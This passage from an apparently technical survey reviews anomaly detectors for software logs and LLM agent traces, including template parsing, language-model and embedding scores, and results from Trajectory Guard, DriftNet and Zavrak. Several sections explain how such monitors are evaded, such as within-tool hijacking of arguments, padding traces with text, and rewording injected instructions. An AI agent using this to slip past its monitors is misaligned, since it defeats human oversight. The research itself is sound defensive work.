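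On HDFS, none of the 21 rank correlations between parsing accuracy and a detector's F1 score reached 0.7, the level that Khan and colleagues count as strong. They conclude that accurate parsing does not necessarily improve detection. In the starkest example, two sets of templates had almost the same grouping accuracy (0.37 and 0.40), but DeepLog's F1 was 0.73 with one and 0.10 with the other. Accuracy still had some relevance, since 17 of the 21 correlations were positive and four were above 0.6.

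Khan and colleagues explain this with a property called distinguishability. Let τ be the function that turns a log into its sequence of templates, and let *L*ₙ and *L*ₐ be the sets of normal and abnormal logs. The parser distinguishes them if

τ(*L*ₙ) ∩ τ(*L*ₐ) = ∅

A detector that uses only the sequence of templates must give two logs with the same sequence the same score, so it can separate normal logs from abnormal ones only if no normal log has the same sequence as an abnormal one. A parser that splits one true type into three loses accuracy but can still keep the logs distinct. Merging two types can give a normal log and an abnormal log the same sequence.

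To measure the effect, Khan and colleagues took each distinguishable set of templates and merged the most common ones until at least one normal and one abnormal log coincided. When a parser's templates already failed to distinguish the logs, they removed a few normal logs instead. The table shows the average F1 on HDFS for four of the detectors:

| Detector | Distinguishable | Not distinguishable |
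|---|---|---|
| DeepLog | 0.676 | 0.508 |
| PLELog, another neural network | 0.635 | 0.226 |
| Random forest | 0.890 | 0.624 |
| Support vector machine | 0.876 | 0.832 |

The other three detectors also got worse. Perhaps only a few logs became identical in this test, so much of the loss probably has another cause. Merging the most common templates removes information from nearly every session, including sessions that can still be told apart.

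Too many templates can be just as harmful. The parser LogCluster found 39,998 templates in the HDFS data, where the source code has 26, so each template covered an average of 7.5 messages instead of about 11,500. With these templates, DeepLog's F1 was 0.26, and the support vector machine's was zero.

Two earlier studies also found that parsing affects anomaly detection. *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2022) tested five detectors with four parsers. Khan and colleagues report that DeepLog's F1 on the Spirit logs was 0.755 with the parser IPLoM and 0.609 with Drain. The 2022 paper explains that Drain often produces extra event types, which hinder detectors that predict the next event. Detectors that compare the meaning of templates handled parsing errors better.

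*Log-based Anomaly Detection Without Log Parsing* (2021), which proposes skipping the categories, corrected the parsers' errors on BGL by hand and compared two detectors' results before and after the corrections. It concludes that parsing accuracy does affect detection. This is compatible with the weak correlations on HDFS, since correcting a parser's errors can restore distinctions the detector needs, while a parser with higher overall accuracy may still miss them.

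Even with a correct parser, the detector can raise false alarms when a program's log messages change. Modern systems can gain hundreds of new logging statements a month, according to He and colleagues. Suppose a developer rewords "Took * seconds to deallocate network" as "Network deallocated in * seconds". Drain correctly makes a new template, but DeepLog's network has no output for it, so the template can't be among the accepted candidates. DeepLog would flag every session with the new message until someone retrained the network, even though the program still does the same thing.

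### Language models as parsers

Recent parsers use language models to address some of these weaknesses. *LogParser-LLM* (2024) combines a tree like Drain's with templates written by a language model. A single placeholder in these templates can stand for several words, so deleting one file and deleting two files could be assigned the same type. *SCOPE* (2026) keeps much of Drain's design, but it searches from both ends of a message, adjusts the depth of the search to the message's length, and adds a step that uses the message's meaning.

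*NLLog* (2026) rewrites each event as a sentence in plain English. A small language model turns each sentence into an embedding, and a classifier uses the embeddings to identify anomalous sessions. On BGL, mean F1 was 97.0% with sentences and 88.5% with Drain template identifiers. The classifier learned from labelled anomalies, so the result does not show how much a detector trained only on normal logs would gain from using sentences. The identifiers are also a weak baseline because they contain little information about an event that a language model can use.

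Before using NLLog on a new system, the operator measures how much of the log NLLog's specific rules can rewrite and how much goes to a generic fallback. A monitor for agents could similarly report the share of actions it puts in an "other" category. If that share were 30%, the fixed categories would fail to describe much of what the agent does.

These methods make better categories from varied text, but they don't stop new kinds of action from appearing. A language model that can add a category whenever nothing fits also has an open vocabulary. If it must choose from a fixed list, it has to assign an unexpected action to an existing category, and that choice determines whether the detector can flag the action.

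### Logs from different agents

Each agent framework writes logs in its own format, which is a further problem for an operator with several agents. Wang and colleagues reviewed 90 studies of agent logs, five of them mainly about converting events into a common format. Four of the five use hand-written rules. ADP, for example, converts each source's actions and observations into shared types, and AgentPex has a separate adapter for each kind of trace. VCC works like a compiler and parses raw traces into a typed intermediate form.

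Hand-written rules give the same result every time, and a person can inspect them. But for ADP, AgentPex and VCC, someone has to write a new mapping, adapter or parser whenever a new format appears. Until someone does, the detector either ignores the new source or treats its actions as unknown.

FOAP, a system by Billiris and Gill, instead has a language model convert events while the agent is running. It accepts events without a known format and keeps the raw version of each. According to Wang and colleagues, this makes FOAP more tolerant of changing event structures than fixed rules are. However, its prototype succeeded less often as events became more varied, even though handling varied events is a reason to choose it over fixed rules. It also slowed down when events were more complex or more of them arrived at once.

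Two events may still differ in meaning after being successfully converted to the same form, because the shared types depend on the rules and conventions of each source. This is one of Wang and colleagues' main findings. *CSTS* (2026) similarly argues that common formats for security logs reduce differences in syntax but do not guarantee stable meaning.

Suppose a converter maps actions from two agents to the same type, "send message", but the first agent's action queues a draft for a person to approve, while the second's sends the message at once. A detector trained on the first agent would treat frequent sending as normal. It would judge the second agent the same way, even though the same sequence of types has very different consequences there.

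### Coarse and fine categories

The choice of level determines which mistakes a detector makes. Suppose an agent has run 1,000 shell commands, 400 of which used `cat` to print a source file, and has never opened a credential file. It now prints two files for the first time, a new source file and the file of Amazon keys. The table gives the surprisal of these two commands, calculated from overall frequencies with one added to every count. The calculation assumes 20 symbols at each of the two middle levels and 701 at the level of exact commands. Every level includes a symbol for "unknown" in its total.

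| Level | New source file (bits) | Credential file (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tool name and argument types | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Purpose | 1.35 | 9.99 |
| Exact command | 10.73 | 10.73 |

With coarse categories, both commands look routine. At the level of exact commands, both look equally strange, so the monitor would raise an alarm for every new source file. Categories based on purpose distinguish them, but only because someone had made credential files a separate category. If the list had only "source file", "credential file" and "other file", and the agent printed a text file of customers' home addresses, whether the monitor raised an alarm would depend on how often the agent opened files in the "other file" category.

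Coarse categories can hide an odd order as well as an odd action. Run X, in which the agent commits without testing, contains the unfamiliar pair "edit, commit". If a broader category, "work on code", covers both edits and tests, run X becomes list, read, work, commit, and every pair in it also appears in the normal runs. The shortest foreign sequence is then "read, work, commit", so by Tan and Maxion's rule, detecting the run requires a window of three instead of two. Broader categories may therefore require longer windows, which need more normal data, and this offsets part of the benefit of having fewer symbols.

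The right level of detail also depends on the agent. An agent that deploys software may read credentials on every run, so its categories need to separate the credentials it needs from all others. An agent that only summarises documents should probably never read credentials, so one category for all of them is enough. An operator can use fine categories for sensitive actions and coarse ones for the rest, but has to know beforehand which actions are sensitive.

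### When the same action gets a different category

Fixed rules give the same category to the same input, but a language model may not. Models usually choose their output partly at random, so repeating a request can give a different answer. Some actions also fit more than one category. A script that reformats code and then tests it could count as an edit or a test, and a small change in the instructions or the surrounding log may change which category the model chooses. A new version of the model may also classify such actions differently.

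Wang and colleagues found that when studies use models or people to divide traces into meaningful units, the result depends on how the analysis is configured or on the analyst's judgement. Linking each unit to the raw events behind it lets others check the unit, but a second attempt could still produce different units.

Even a small rate of disagreement can affect a detector with a stored baseline. If a model gives 2% of actions a different category from the usual one, independently of each other, then 33% of 20-action traces contain at least one such change. Each change can cause several mismatches in a window store, even though the agent did nothing unusual.

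Inconsistent labels in the training logs can also cause missed anomalies. Suppose the model once labels the test in run A as a "read", so the store contains the window "edit, read, commit". If the agent later edits a file, reads it again and commits it without a test, its actions match that window and the skipped test is not flagged. A frequency threshold like t-stide's could remove the mistaken window, but it would also remove harmless windows that are equally rare.

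A new version of the labelling model can change many labels at once. If the old version labelled every change to a file as "edit" and the new one uses "edit code" and "edit settings", the baseline contains no window with either new label. Every trace with an edit would then raise alarms, and a real attack among them would be hard to notice.

Storing the category of each distinct action and reusing it keeps the labels of repeated actions consistent, but it doesn't help with new actions. For those, an operator can keep using the same model version for as long as it is available. When the version changes, an operator who has kept the raw events, as FOAP does, can relabel the old logs with the new version and rebuild the baseline.

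Wang and colleagues propose "semantic contracts" between agent frameworks. These would define basic concepts such as a tool call, a message or a delegation, and would have version numbers and compatibility rules. A detector's categories need to be defined and versioned in the same way. Its baseline should include the version of the action-to-category mapping used to build it, and the detector should score only traces mapped with that version.

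## Can a detector score the content of an action instead of its name?

Sorting actions into categories discards part of their text, and someone has to decide beforehand which part doesn't matter. A detector can avoid that decision by scoring the text itself. It can compute how probable the text is, piece by piece, or convert the text into an embedding and measure its distance from the embeddings of past actions. Neither method needs a fixed list of actions, because both can score a new tool name or command like any other text.

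### Spelling an action out

A character model treats an action as a string and gives each character a probability based on the characters before it. This is the chain rule again, applied to characters instead of actions. There are only 95 printable characters, and a neural network gives each one a nonzero probability at every position, so no string has probability zero.

If a coding agent has run `npm run test` hundreds of times and now runs `npm run lint` for the first time, the two commands share their first eight characters. If the model gives each of those characters a probability of 0.99, together they add only 0.12 bits of surprisal. The "l" breaks the pattern, so the model might give it a probability of 1/128, which adds 7 bits. It might give the last three letters 1/8 each, which adds 9 bits in total. The new command then scores 16.1 bits, while a string of twelve characters with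 a probability of 1/95 each would score 79 bits. A detector that replaced every new action with the same "unknown" symbol would give both strings the same score.

A character model also spares the designer from guessing how many unseen actions there could be, which was necessary when each had a fixed probability. If the model also predicts where each string ends, the probabilities of all possible strings add up to at most 1, however many there are. The model doesn't treat the typing error "emasc" as a wholly new action, since it shares its first three letters with "emacs".

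Current LLMs process text as word pieces, a compromise between characters and whole words. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into pieces from a fixed list, which typically has tens of thousands of entries. It keeps common words whole and breaks rare ones into shorter pieces, down to single characters if necessary. The command `npm run lint` might be three or four pieces instead of 12 characters, so the model can use more of the earlier log with the same amount of computation.

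Either kind of model can also condition on the text of earlier actions. If `npm run test` has followed every edit so far, the model assigns a low probability to `git commit` straight after an edit. A single score can therefore detect both unusual wording and unusual order.

### Character models on login records

*Recurrent Neural Network Language Models for Open Vocabulary Event-Level Cyber Anomaly Detection* (Tuor, Baerwolf and colleagues, 2017) tested this approach on 58 days of logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory. During the first 30 days, a red team (testers who attack a system with its owner's permission) took over user accounts. The test used the login records, which list the users and computers involved, the type of login and whether it succeeded. The records contain over 80,000 source users and 16,000 source computers, and new ones keep appearing, so the vocabulary is open.

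They compared two ways of splitting a record. The word models split it at the separators between fields, keep the frequent words, and replace everything else with an "unknown" symbol. The character models use the printable characters and need no such symbol. In both cases, a recurrent network predicts each word or character, either from those before it or from those on both sides. A record's score is its average surprisal per word or character.

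The detector scores each day's records with the model from the day before, and then trains on that day's records. This keeps the model up to date with new users and computers, but it also trains the model on any attacks that happened that day.

The table shows the AUROC for individual records. In the last column, the detector subtracts the user's average score for the day, which corrects for users whose behaviour is always hard to predict.

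| Model | Raw score | Minus the user's daily average |
|---|---|---|
| Words, earlier text only | 0.932 | 0.964 |
| Words, text on both sides | 0.895 | 0.974 |
| Characters, earlier text only | 0.935 | 0.940 |
| Characters, text on both sides | 0.979 | 0.973 |

The best character model reached 0.979 and the best word model reached 0.974. The main practical difference is speed, because the word model needs the user's daily average, so the operator has to wait for the day to end. The word model's scores are easier to explain, since an analyst can see which field of the record was improbable. Tuor and colleagues also used the known attacks to tune their models on the first 12 days, so the detector relied partly on labels.

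The two older methods used 108 summary features for each user and day, so they could only score whole days. Comparing them with the 0.98 would exaggerate the language models' advantage. For whole days, the best language model had an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.763 for the better of the older methods, an isolation forest.

The best character model found 80% of the attacks by flagging 3% of the records, and all of them by flagging 12%. Attacks made up less than 0.001% of the records, so flagging 3% would produce at least 3,700 false alarms for every attack found.

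Tuor and colleagues also added a second network that summarised the user's earlier records. This did not improve the results, and the best character model with it scored 0.969. They suggest that the daily training had already stored each user's habits in the model. The experiment therefore shows that a text model can find odd combinations within one record, such as a user at an unfamiliar computer, but it provides little evidence about odd sequences of records. The laboratory had also replaced the real names with codes such as "C625", so the character model would have been able to infer little from the spelling of a new name. The spelling of a new shell command is usually more informative.

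### Surprising but harmless, probable but harmful

Some harmless text is impossible to predict. An account address on the Ethereum payment network is 160 bits long, and *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a newly generated address has a negligible chance of matching one in existing data. Even a perfect model would give a new address a surprisal of about 160 bits, ten times that of the first use of the linter in the example above. Agents' logs contain many similar strings, including session numbers, file checksums and the names of temporary folders.

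Subtracting the entropy brings a random string's score down to about zero if the model predicts that random characters come next. But encrypted data that an attacker puts in the same place also scores about zero. Replacing random strings with a placeholder before scoring has the same weakness.

Length causes a second problem, as it does when a detector combines the scores of steps. The total surprisal grows with every character, and the mean can hide a short malicious addition. If an attacker adds 20 characters at 5 bits each to a build command of 650 characters at 0.5 bits each, the mean rises only from 0.50 to 0.63 bits per character. The detector could instead use the highest mean over a short stretch of characters, like the moving window over the steps of a trace, but a random identifier would also score high.

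The most serious problem is that harmful text can be probable. The command `cat ~/.aws/credentials` is short, correctly spelled and similar to thousands of harmless commands. In "living off the land" attacks, intruders use programs that are already on the machine. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025), which describes a way to generate training examples for attack detectors, therefore uses two catalogues of the same system programs, one listing malicious uses and the other legitimate uses. Microsoft's build program `msbuild.exe`, for example, is in both. An LLM agent that follows a planted instruction also writes the harmful command itself, probably in the same style as its harmless commands.

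*SENTINEL* (2026) detects such attacks on Windows command lines. One part processes word pieces to recognise what a command is for, such as copying the Windows password store. Another processes raw characters to find disguises, such as a command hidden in an encoded string. *SENTINEL* also includes an anomaly score, but the final step is a classifier that uses all the parts to classify the command as malicious or benign.

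### Scoring logs with pretrained language models

Tuor and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, but newer detectors often start from a language model already trained on large amounts of general text. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of language models for log analysis, describes methods that treat a log as anomalous if a model trained on or adapted to normal behaviour predicts it poorly.

A pretrained language model still needs training on the system's own logs. *ADALog* (2025) scores blanked-out parts of log entries, much as LogBERT scores blanked-out event types. In tests on the BGL, Thunderbird and Spirit logs, the pretrained model's accuracy was low at every threshold. Further training on normal logs improved it at each one. According to the paper, this training teaches the model regular features of the logs, such as numbers and addresses, and so reduces false alarms.

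*Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (Otsu, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPTAIN, a system that scores nearly raw log entries with a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. CAPTAIN trains only on benign logs. A second network condenses the preceding entries into a short summary for the language model, which then computes the perplexity of the current entry. A filter smooths the scores over neighbouring entries, because attacks tend to produce many suspicious entries close together.

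The researchers compared CAPTAIN with AIRTAG, an older system that turns each log entry into an embedding of 128 numbers and uses a one-class support vector machine to learn a boundary around the normal embeddings. They tested both on ATLAS, ten sets of browser, network and system logs with staged attacks. The table gives the published average AUROC. A token is a word piece.

| Log entries | CAPTAIN (probability) | AIRTAG (embedding) |
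|---|---|---|
| Prepared by hand-written rules, up to 32 tokens | 0.983 | 0.958 |
| Prepared by hand-written rules, up to 64 tokens | 0.961 | 0.798 |
| Nearly raw, up to 512 tokens | 0.929 | 0.684 |

Otsu and colleagues suggest that AIRTAG loses accuracy because one short embedding has to represent more and more text, so normal entries spread out and overlap with malicious ones. CAPTAIN scores every token, so it does not have this bottleneck.

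The published averages overstate how well both systems perform. When a system ranked normal entries above malicious ones, giving an AUROC below 0.5, Otsu and colleagues reversed the ranking before averaging. An operator couldn't do this without already knowing which entries were malicious. Without the reversals, the averages for nearly raw logs are 0.880 and 0.638.

A detector that treats surprise as a sign of attack can rank harmless activity as more suspicious than an attack. In one of the reversed results, on the set called S2, CAPTAIN's AUROC was only 0.25, so malicious entries usually had a lower perplexity than normal ones. Otsu and colleagues attribute this to a large number of benign entries that occur only in that set.

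The staged attacks may also have been too easy to recognise. Every malicious entry contains one of three strings, such as `payload.exe`, so a search for those strings would have identified them all. A real intruder can choose a file name that resembles legitimate ones, so the results provide little evidence about detecting attacks that use ordinary wording.

Including earlier entries as context helped CAPTAIN only slightly. In a separate test, the average AUROC was 0.866 with no earlier entries, 0.886 with one, and about 0.87 with five or nine. Smoothing the scores raised the average from 0.889 to 0.929. As in Tuor and colleagues' experiment, most of the useful information was in the individual entries rather than their order.

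### Judging an action by its neighbours

A common measure of how close two embeddings are is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Let *e*(*x*) be the embedding of action *x*. The simplest detector compares a new action with every action in the normal logs and uses its distance from the nearest one as the score:

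score(*x*) = 1 − maxᵢ cos(*e*(*x*), *e*(*x*ᵢ))

Suppose the log contains "run the tests", with the embedding (0.6, 0.8). Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two for simplicity. If "check the code style" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), its similarity to "run the tests" is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, so its score is 0.04. If "delete all backups" has the embedding (0.8, −0.6), its similarity is zero and its score is 1. Neither action is in the log, but the detector can still treat the style check as nearly normal and the deletion as highly unusual.

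This score does not account for the order of actions. To find a familiar action at an unusual point in the sequence, the detector also needs a sequence model that takes embeddings as input.

### Trajectory Guard: two tests in one network

*Trajectory Guard* uses such a model. The paper first found that averaging the embeddings of a trace hides an odd step. It then trained an encoder to place each trace near its task. This raised F1 to about 0.82, but the encoder still ignored the order of steps. The final design compares each trace with its task and also checks the sequence of steps.

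One part of the network converts the embedding of the task into 128 numbers. Another part is a recurrent autoencoder, which processes the embeddings of the steps in order, compresses the whole trace into 128 numbers, and then tries to rebuild the original sequence from them. Training minimises

L = max(0, *d*(task, own trace) − *d*(task, other trace) + 1) + 0.5 × reconstruction error

Here *d* is the distance between the two sets of 128 numbers. Suppose the task is to repair a date format, its own trace is at distance 0.4, and a trace from a flight booking is at distance 1.1. The first term is then 0.4 − 1.1 + 1 = 0.3, so training moves the task's own trace closer or the other trace further away. The term becomes zero when the other trace is at least 1 further from the task than the task's own trace is. The reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt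 step embeddings, and it should be large for a sequence unlike those in training.

Trajectory Guard has no hand-written rules, although Zavrak lists it as a rule-based system. Its network was trained on 5,752 normal traces, and its threshold was chosen using a separate set of normal and artificially altered traces.

On the main test set, Trajectory Guard had an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.69 for the best detector on averaged embeddings, a variational autoencoder. In a separate test, the network had an F1 of 0.82 when trained only to compare the task with the trace, 0.75 when trained only on reconstruction, and 0.92 when trained on both. It took 32 milliseconds per trace on a GPU, while the language models that judged the same traces took over half a second.

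The detector did worse on long traces, with an F1 of 0.96 for traces of 2 to 5 steps and 0.87 for those of 11 or more. The paper attributes this to the network summarizing every trace in 128 numbers, regardless of length. Long normal traces are then harder to rebuild, so the network raises more false alarms.

The language model GPT-5 created the anomalies in the main test by inserting one to three steps into normal traces, with instructions to make them plausible in form but wrong in meaning. In one example, an agent that handles a phone contract also searches for new apps to download. The paper acknowledges that relying on GPT-5's anomalies risks circularity. Because the test only inserts steps, it also does not show whether Trajectory Guard would detect an anomaly like Run X, which is suspicious because a step is missing.

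Trajectory Guard was also tested on two outside collections with more realistic attacks and failures. It flagged 86% of 3,802 attacked traces from RAS-Eval and 92% of 184 failed runs from Who&When, a collection of logs from cooperating agents. Neither test included normal traces from the same source, so there is no false-positive rate, and a detector that flagged every trace would have scored 100%. The traces also came from different agents than the training data did, so Trajectory Guard may have flagged some of them only because their format was different.

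### What content adds to tool names

Zavrak compared detectors that use the content of tool calls with detectors that use only metadata. The metadata consists of the tool's name, the length of its response, and a number computed from the arguments that changes when they change but does not show what they mean. The content consists of a 384-dimensional embedding of the arguments and another of the response. The detectors learned from sessions labelled as normal or attacked.

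The main test used RAS-Eval, with no task in both training and test data. The table gives the AUROC.

| Detector | Features | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network | Metadata | 0.640 |
| Graph neural network | Content | 0.917 |
| Ordinary neural network | Content | 0.896 |
| Logistic regression | Content | 0.917 |
| XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees | Content | 0.975 |

The graph network links consecutive calls, as well as calls where one response supplies an argument for another. The last three detectors use only the average and maximum of each embedding dimension over the session, so they ignore these links and the order of calls. XGBoost still did best, detecting 93% of attacked sessions with a false-positive rate of 7%.

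The metadata detector's AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.898 when training and test data shared tasks, because tool names can identify the task and the detector can learn which tasks were mostly attacked in training. The content detectors also improved, but less. The AUROC of a graph network with content features rose from 0.891 to 0.992.

The attacks in RAS-Eval mostly change arguments and responses without changing the choice of tools, so a detector that examines only the sequence of tools has little to find. The order of actions could be much more useful for detecting attacks that add, remove or rearrange steps.

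The results also don't show that embeddings can detect attacks without labelled examples. In Trajectory Guard, averaged embeddings were nearly useless when the detector trained only on normal traces. XGBoost could learn from thousands of attacked sessions which parts of the embeddings matter, while a detector without labels must treat any variation as potentially suspicious. Zavrak also pretrained a graph network on normal sessions before training it on labels, but this brought no reliable benefit. When the network used 10% of the labels, its AUROC was 0.686 with pretraining and 0.800 without it.

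The high scores on RAS-Eval may partly reflect how its creators collected the data. Eight language models produced the normal sessions, but only one of them produced the attacked ones. Zavrak showed that metadata could not identify that model, but was unable to rule out that the embeddings captured its writing style. Also, 93% of the attacks falsified a tool's response, so a detector could often find the attack in what the agent received rather than in what it did.

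On ATBench, where sessions are shorter and the attacks are subtler, no detector had an AUROC above 0.784. The best one, a random forest, flagged 61% of the unsafe sessions and 21% of the safe ones.

### Similar words, different effects

Embeddings measure how similar two texts are, which can differ greatly from how similar their effects are. The following commands change who may use a private key file:

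- `chmod 600 id_rsa` lets only the file's owner read and change it.
- `chmod 666 id_rsa` lets every user on the machine read and change it.

The commands differ in two characters out of 16, so a general-purpose encoder will probably place them close together. Conversely, the command `rm notes.txt` and a short Python program that deletes the same file look very different but have the same effect.

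A character model may do better on the first pair. If the agent has always used 600, the model gives a very low probability to a 6 in place of the first 0, so the surprisal there can be high even though the rest of the command is routine. But a harmless change, such as the stricter setting 400, would score just as high.

Attackers can use this weakness by calling only tools that the user's task already requires, but changing a sensitive argument such as the recipient, file path or permission. *ToolFence* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do with their tools, calls this within-tool hijacking.

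Zavrak's results suggest that such attacks are hard to detect from embeddings, even with labelled examples. The table shows the share of attacks that the graph network detected in one of the three test runs.

| What the attacker changed | Attacks | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and response | 527 | 86.9% |
| Response only | 77 | 81.8% |
| Arguments only | 57 | 36.8% |

With only 57 cases, the last figure is imprecise, but the gap is large. According to Zavrak, the gap arises because replacing one file path or document number with another changes the embedding so little that the result can fall within normal variation.

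A better encoder can't solve every such case, because the text may not contain the relevant fact. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) gives the example of an agent that forwards a document, which could be normal teamwork or theft depending on the recipient. The step's text alone isn't enough to tell which. The detector therefore adds four features to each step's embedding, including whether the recipient is one of the user's known contacts. A small transformer then processes the sequence and labels each step as benign, the point where a malicious instruction entered, hijacked, or an attack that the agent resisted.

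DriftNet was trained on labelled traces from AgentDrift, the collection of synthetic traces that Abbasi and colleagues also used. On unseen tasks it had an F1 score of 0.983. It detected 98.6% of the attacks in which the agent followed the malicious instruction for only a step or two, while a simpler detector based on surface features detected 11.1%. Pinjari and Saint-Germain warn that the data are artificially regular. Looking up the fictional people and companies in a trace is enough to classify 86% of traces correctly.

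### New tools and new wording

Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt DriftNet's design and tested it on tools it had not encountered. The rebuilt detector's sentence encoder processes a new tool name as ordinary text. When they left one domain and all its tools out of training, the detector's AUROC on that domain was between 0.90 and 0.96, compared with 0.64 to 0.74 for the recurrent network that uses tool names.

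The thresholds did not stay valid for domains missing from training, even though the ranking was good. With all domains in training, the rebuilt detector's false-positive rate was 0.1%. It rose to 5–11% for three of the missing domains. For the other two, recall fell to 35% and 62%, below the 80% target. An operator who adds a new set of tools would therefore have to check the threshold again, even if the detector can process the new text.

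The ranking itself failed on a different benchmark. After training on AgentDrift, the detector had an AUROC of 0.48 on AgentDojo, no better than chance. When Abbasi and colleagues trained it on other AgentDojo tasks instead, its AUROC was 0.956. The four added features made no detectable difference to either result.

A likely reason is that content detectors can learn the wording of a benchmark instead of the behaviour of a hijacked agent. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases occurs in 99.6% of the successfully attacked traces and in none of the normal ones. Abbasi and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the words in each trace. Its AUROC was 0.996 within AgentDojo but 0.52 after training on AgentDrift. An attacker could reword the instruction to avoid a detector that relies on such phrases.

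Adding text can also hide attacks from the rebuilt detector. Its recall fell from 80% to 53% with the same 1,200 extra characters that hid nearly all attacks from the two detectors that use tool names.

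## Which approach detects more when both are tested on the same logs?

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the logs, thresholds and measures differ. A few studies have run several kinds of detector on the same data, and neither template matching nor probabilistic models did consistently better. On system calls, the two do about equally well. On the standard software logs, a method based on simple statistics scores nearly as high as the best neural networks. On LLM agent traces, detectors that learn from the outcomes of past runs and use the content of each action do much better than DeepLog and LogBERT.

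### Four detectors on system calls

*Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, 1999) compared the window matcher stide, its variant t-stide, a hidden Markov model (HMM) and the rule learner RIPPER. RIPPER learns rules that predict the last call in a window from the calls before it. A window counts as a mismatch if it breaks a rule that was reliable in training.

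They used logs from eight programs, one of which was stide itself:

| Program | Purpose | Normal traces | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| lpr, at two universities | Prints documents | 2,703 and 4,298 | Misuse of file links over 1,001 print jobs |
| named | Looks up internet names | 27 | Buffer overflow |
| xlock | Locks the screen | 72 | Buffer overflow |
| login | Logs users in | 12 | Altered program with a back door |
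| ps | Lists running programs | 24 | Altered program with a back door |
| inetd | Starts network services | 3 | Denial of service |
| stide | Analyses system calls | 13,726 | Denial of service |
| sendmail | Delivers mail | 71,760 | None |

The programs differ in complexity, so Warrender and colleagues varied the amount of training data, adding normal traces for each program until fewer than one new window appeared per ten traces. Like the Good-Turing estimate, this rule uses the rate of new windows as a measure of how complete the log is.

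An attack counted as detected if the detector raised an alarm anywhere in it. Each detector made one decision per window, except the HMM, which made one per call. The false-positive rate was the share of decisions on normal data that were wrong. Many traces have about a thousand calls, so a rate of 0.001 would mean roughly one false alarm per trace.

At suitable thresholds, stide, t-stide and the HMM each had an average detection rate of 96.9%, and RIPPER had 95.3%. The only attack traces they missed came from the altered login program, where RIPPER missed three and the others missed two each. That program was a demanding test because some of its attack traces were ordinary logins in which nobody used the back door.

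The false-positive rates varied by orders of magnitude between programs, but much less between methods on the same program. They were highest for sendmail and for one of the two sets of printing logs, even though sendmail had the most training data. T-stide was consistently the worst of the four methods, and none of the other three was consistently the best.

T-stide did badly because a few windows can make up most of a log. In the long xlock trace, the same five calls keep repeating, so many other normal windows fall below any frequency threshold. If an agent spent most of its time polling a server, t-stide would flag much of its other work.

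The HMM had the best average accuracy, perhaps partly because it generalises in a way that a window store such as stide can't. If a call occurs one, three or four times in a row in training, an HMM will probably accept two in a row, while stide reports mismatches. In these data, such mismatches were always false alarms. The counting method also favoured the HMM, because one misplaced call can produce several mismatched windows in stide but only one improbable call in the HMM.

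Training the HMM on the largest dataset took about two months, compared with a few hours for each of the other methods. Warrender and colleagues gave the HMM about one hidden state for each different call, so the training time grows with the square of the number of different calls. Most of their programs used about 40. With the 2,084 tools in ATBench, the same design would need about 2,700 times as much computation for each recorded action. The amount of computation Stide needs depends much less on the number of different calls.

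Warrender and colleagues concluded that system calls are regular enough for simple methods to work well, and that choosing what to record matters more than how to analyse it. They warned that one more dataset could change which method performed best, and they did not repeat the training of the HMM or RIPPER to measure random variation.

### Do the standard software logs test order at all?

Many detectors for software logs, including DeepLog and LogBERT, are known for their results on a few public datasets. *ContraLog* still used HDFS, BGL and Thunderbird in 2026. The survey *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Log Data* (Landauer, Onder and colleagues, 2022) reported that neural methods had outperformed conventional machine learning.

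A year later, Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger, who also co-wrote the survey, examined the datasets themselves in *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* (2023). They concluded that most of the anomalies are not directly related to the order of events, and that simple techniques are enough for high detection rates. Their accompanying scripts, *anomaly detection log datasets*, apply basic detectors to seven datasets, including HDFS, BGL, Thunderbird and OpenStack.

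For BGL and Thunderbird, the labels help to explain this. *Speed and Performance of Parserless and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods* (2023) notes that each label in these datasets applies to a single line, and that the logs have nothing, such as a session number, to group lines into sequences. Researchers therefore cut the logs into windows. *ContraLog*, for example, uses windows of 60 seconds with at most 256 messages. The simplest way to label a window is to count it as anomalous if at least one of its lines is.

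Under that rule, shuffling the lines in a window never changes its label, so a detector could get a perfect score by recognising anomalous lines one at a time. This would be easy for Thunderbird and Spirit, where Wittkopp and colleagues found that over 99% of the anomalies belong to message types that are always anomalous. Order can still help on BGL, where the messages near an anomaly are often unusual too.

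The rule also makes the share of anomalous windows depend on window size. If 1% of lines were anomalous and spread independently, 18% of windows of 20 lines would be anomalous, and 63% of windows of 100. Scores are therefore not comparable between papers that split the same log differently. *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* found that the grouping of lines, the choice of training data, the share of anomalies and errors in the labels all significantly affected the results of five neural detectors. Papers report an F1 above 0.9 on HDFS for most such detectors, but none of the five worked well under all conditions.

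HDFS is a better test of order because each session follows one block of data and has its own label. Even there, a first-order Markov model did almost as well as DeepLog.

### A detector that only counts

Principal component analysis (PCA) can detect anomalies without using order. It represents each trace by the number of times each event type occurs, then finds the few directions in which these counts vary most among normal traces. The score of a new trace is the part of its counts that those directions can't explain:

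SPE = |(I − PPᵀ)(*y* − μ)|²

Here *y* is the list of counts, μ is its average over the normal traces, the columns of P are the chosen directions, and I is the identity matrix. SPE stands for squared prediction error.

In the coding agent's normal runs, the number of reads varies, and the numbers of edits and tests vary together. Two directions explain all of this variation, so the normal runs score zero:

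| Run | Lists, reads, edits, tests, commits | SPE |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 | 0 |
| C | 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| X (no test) | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| Test before the edit | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Forty edits and tests | 1, 1, 40, 40, 1 | 0 |

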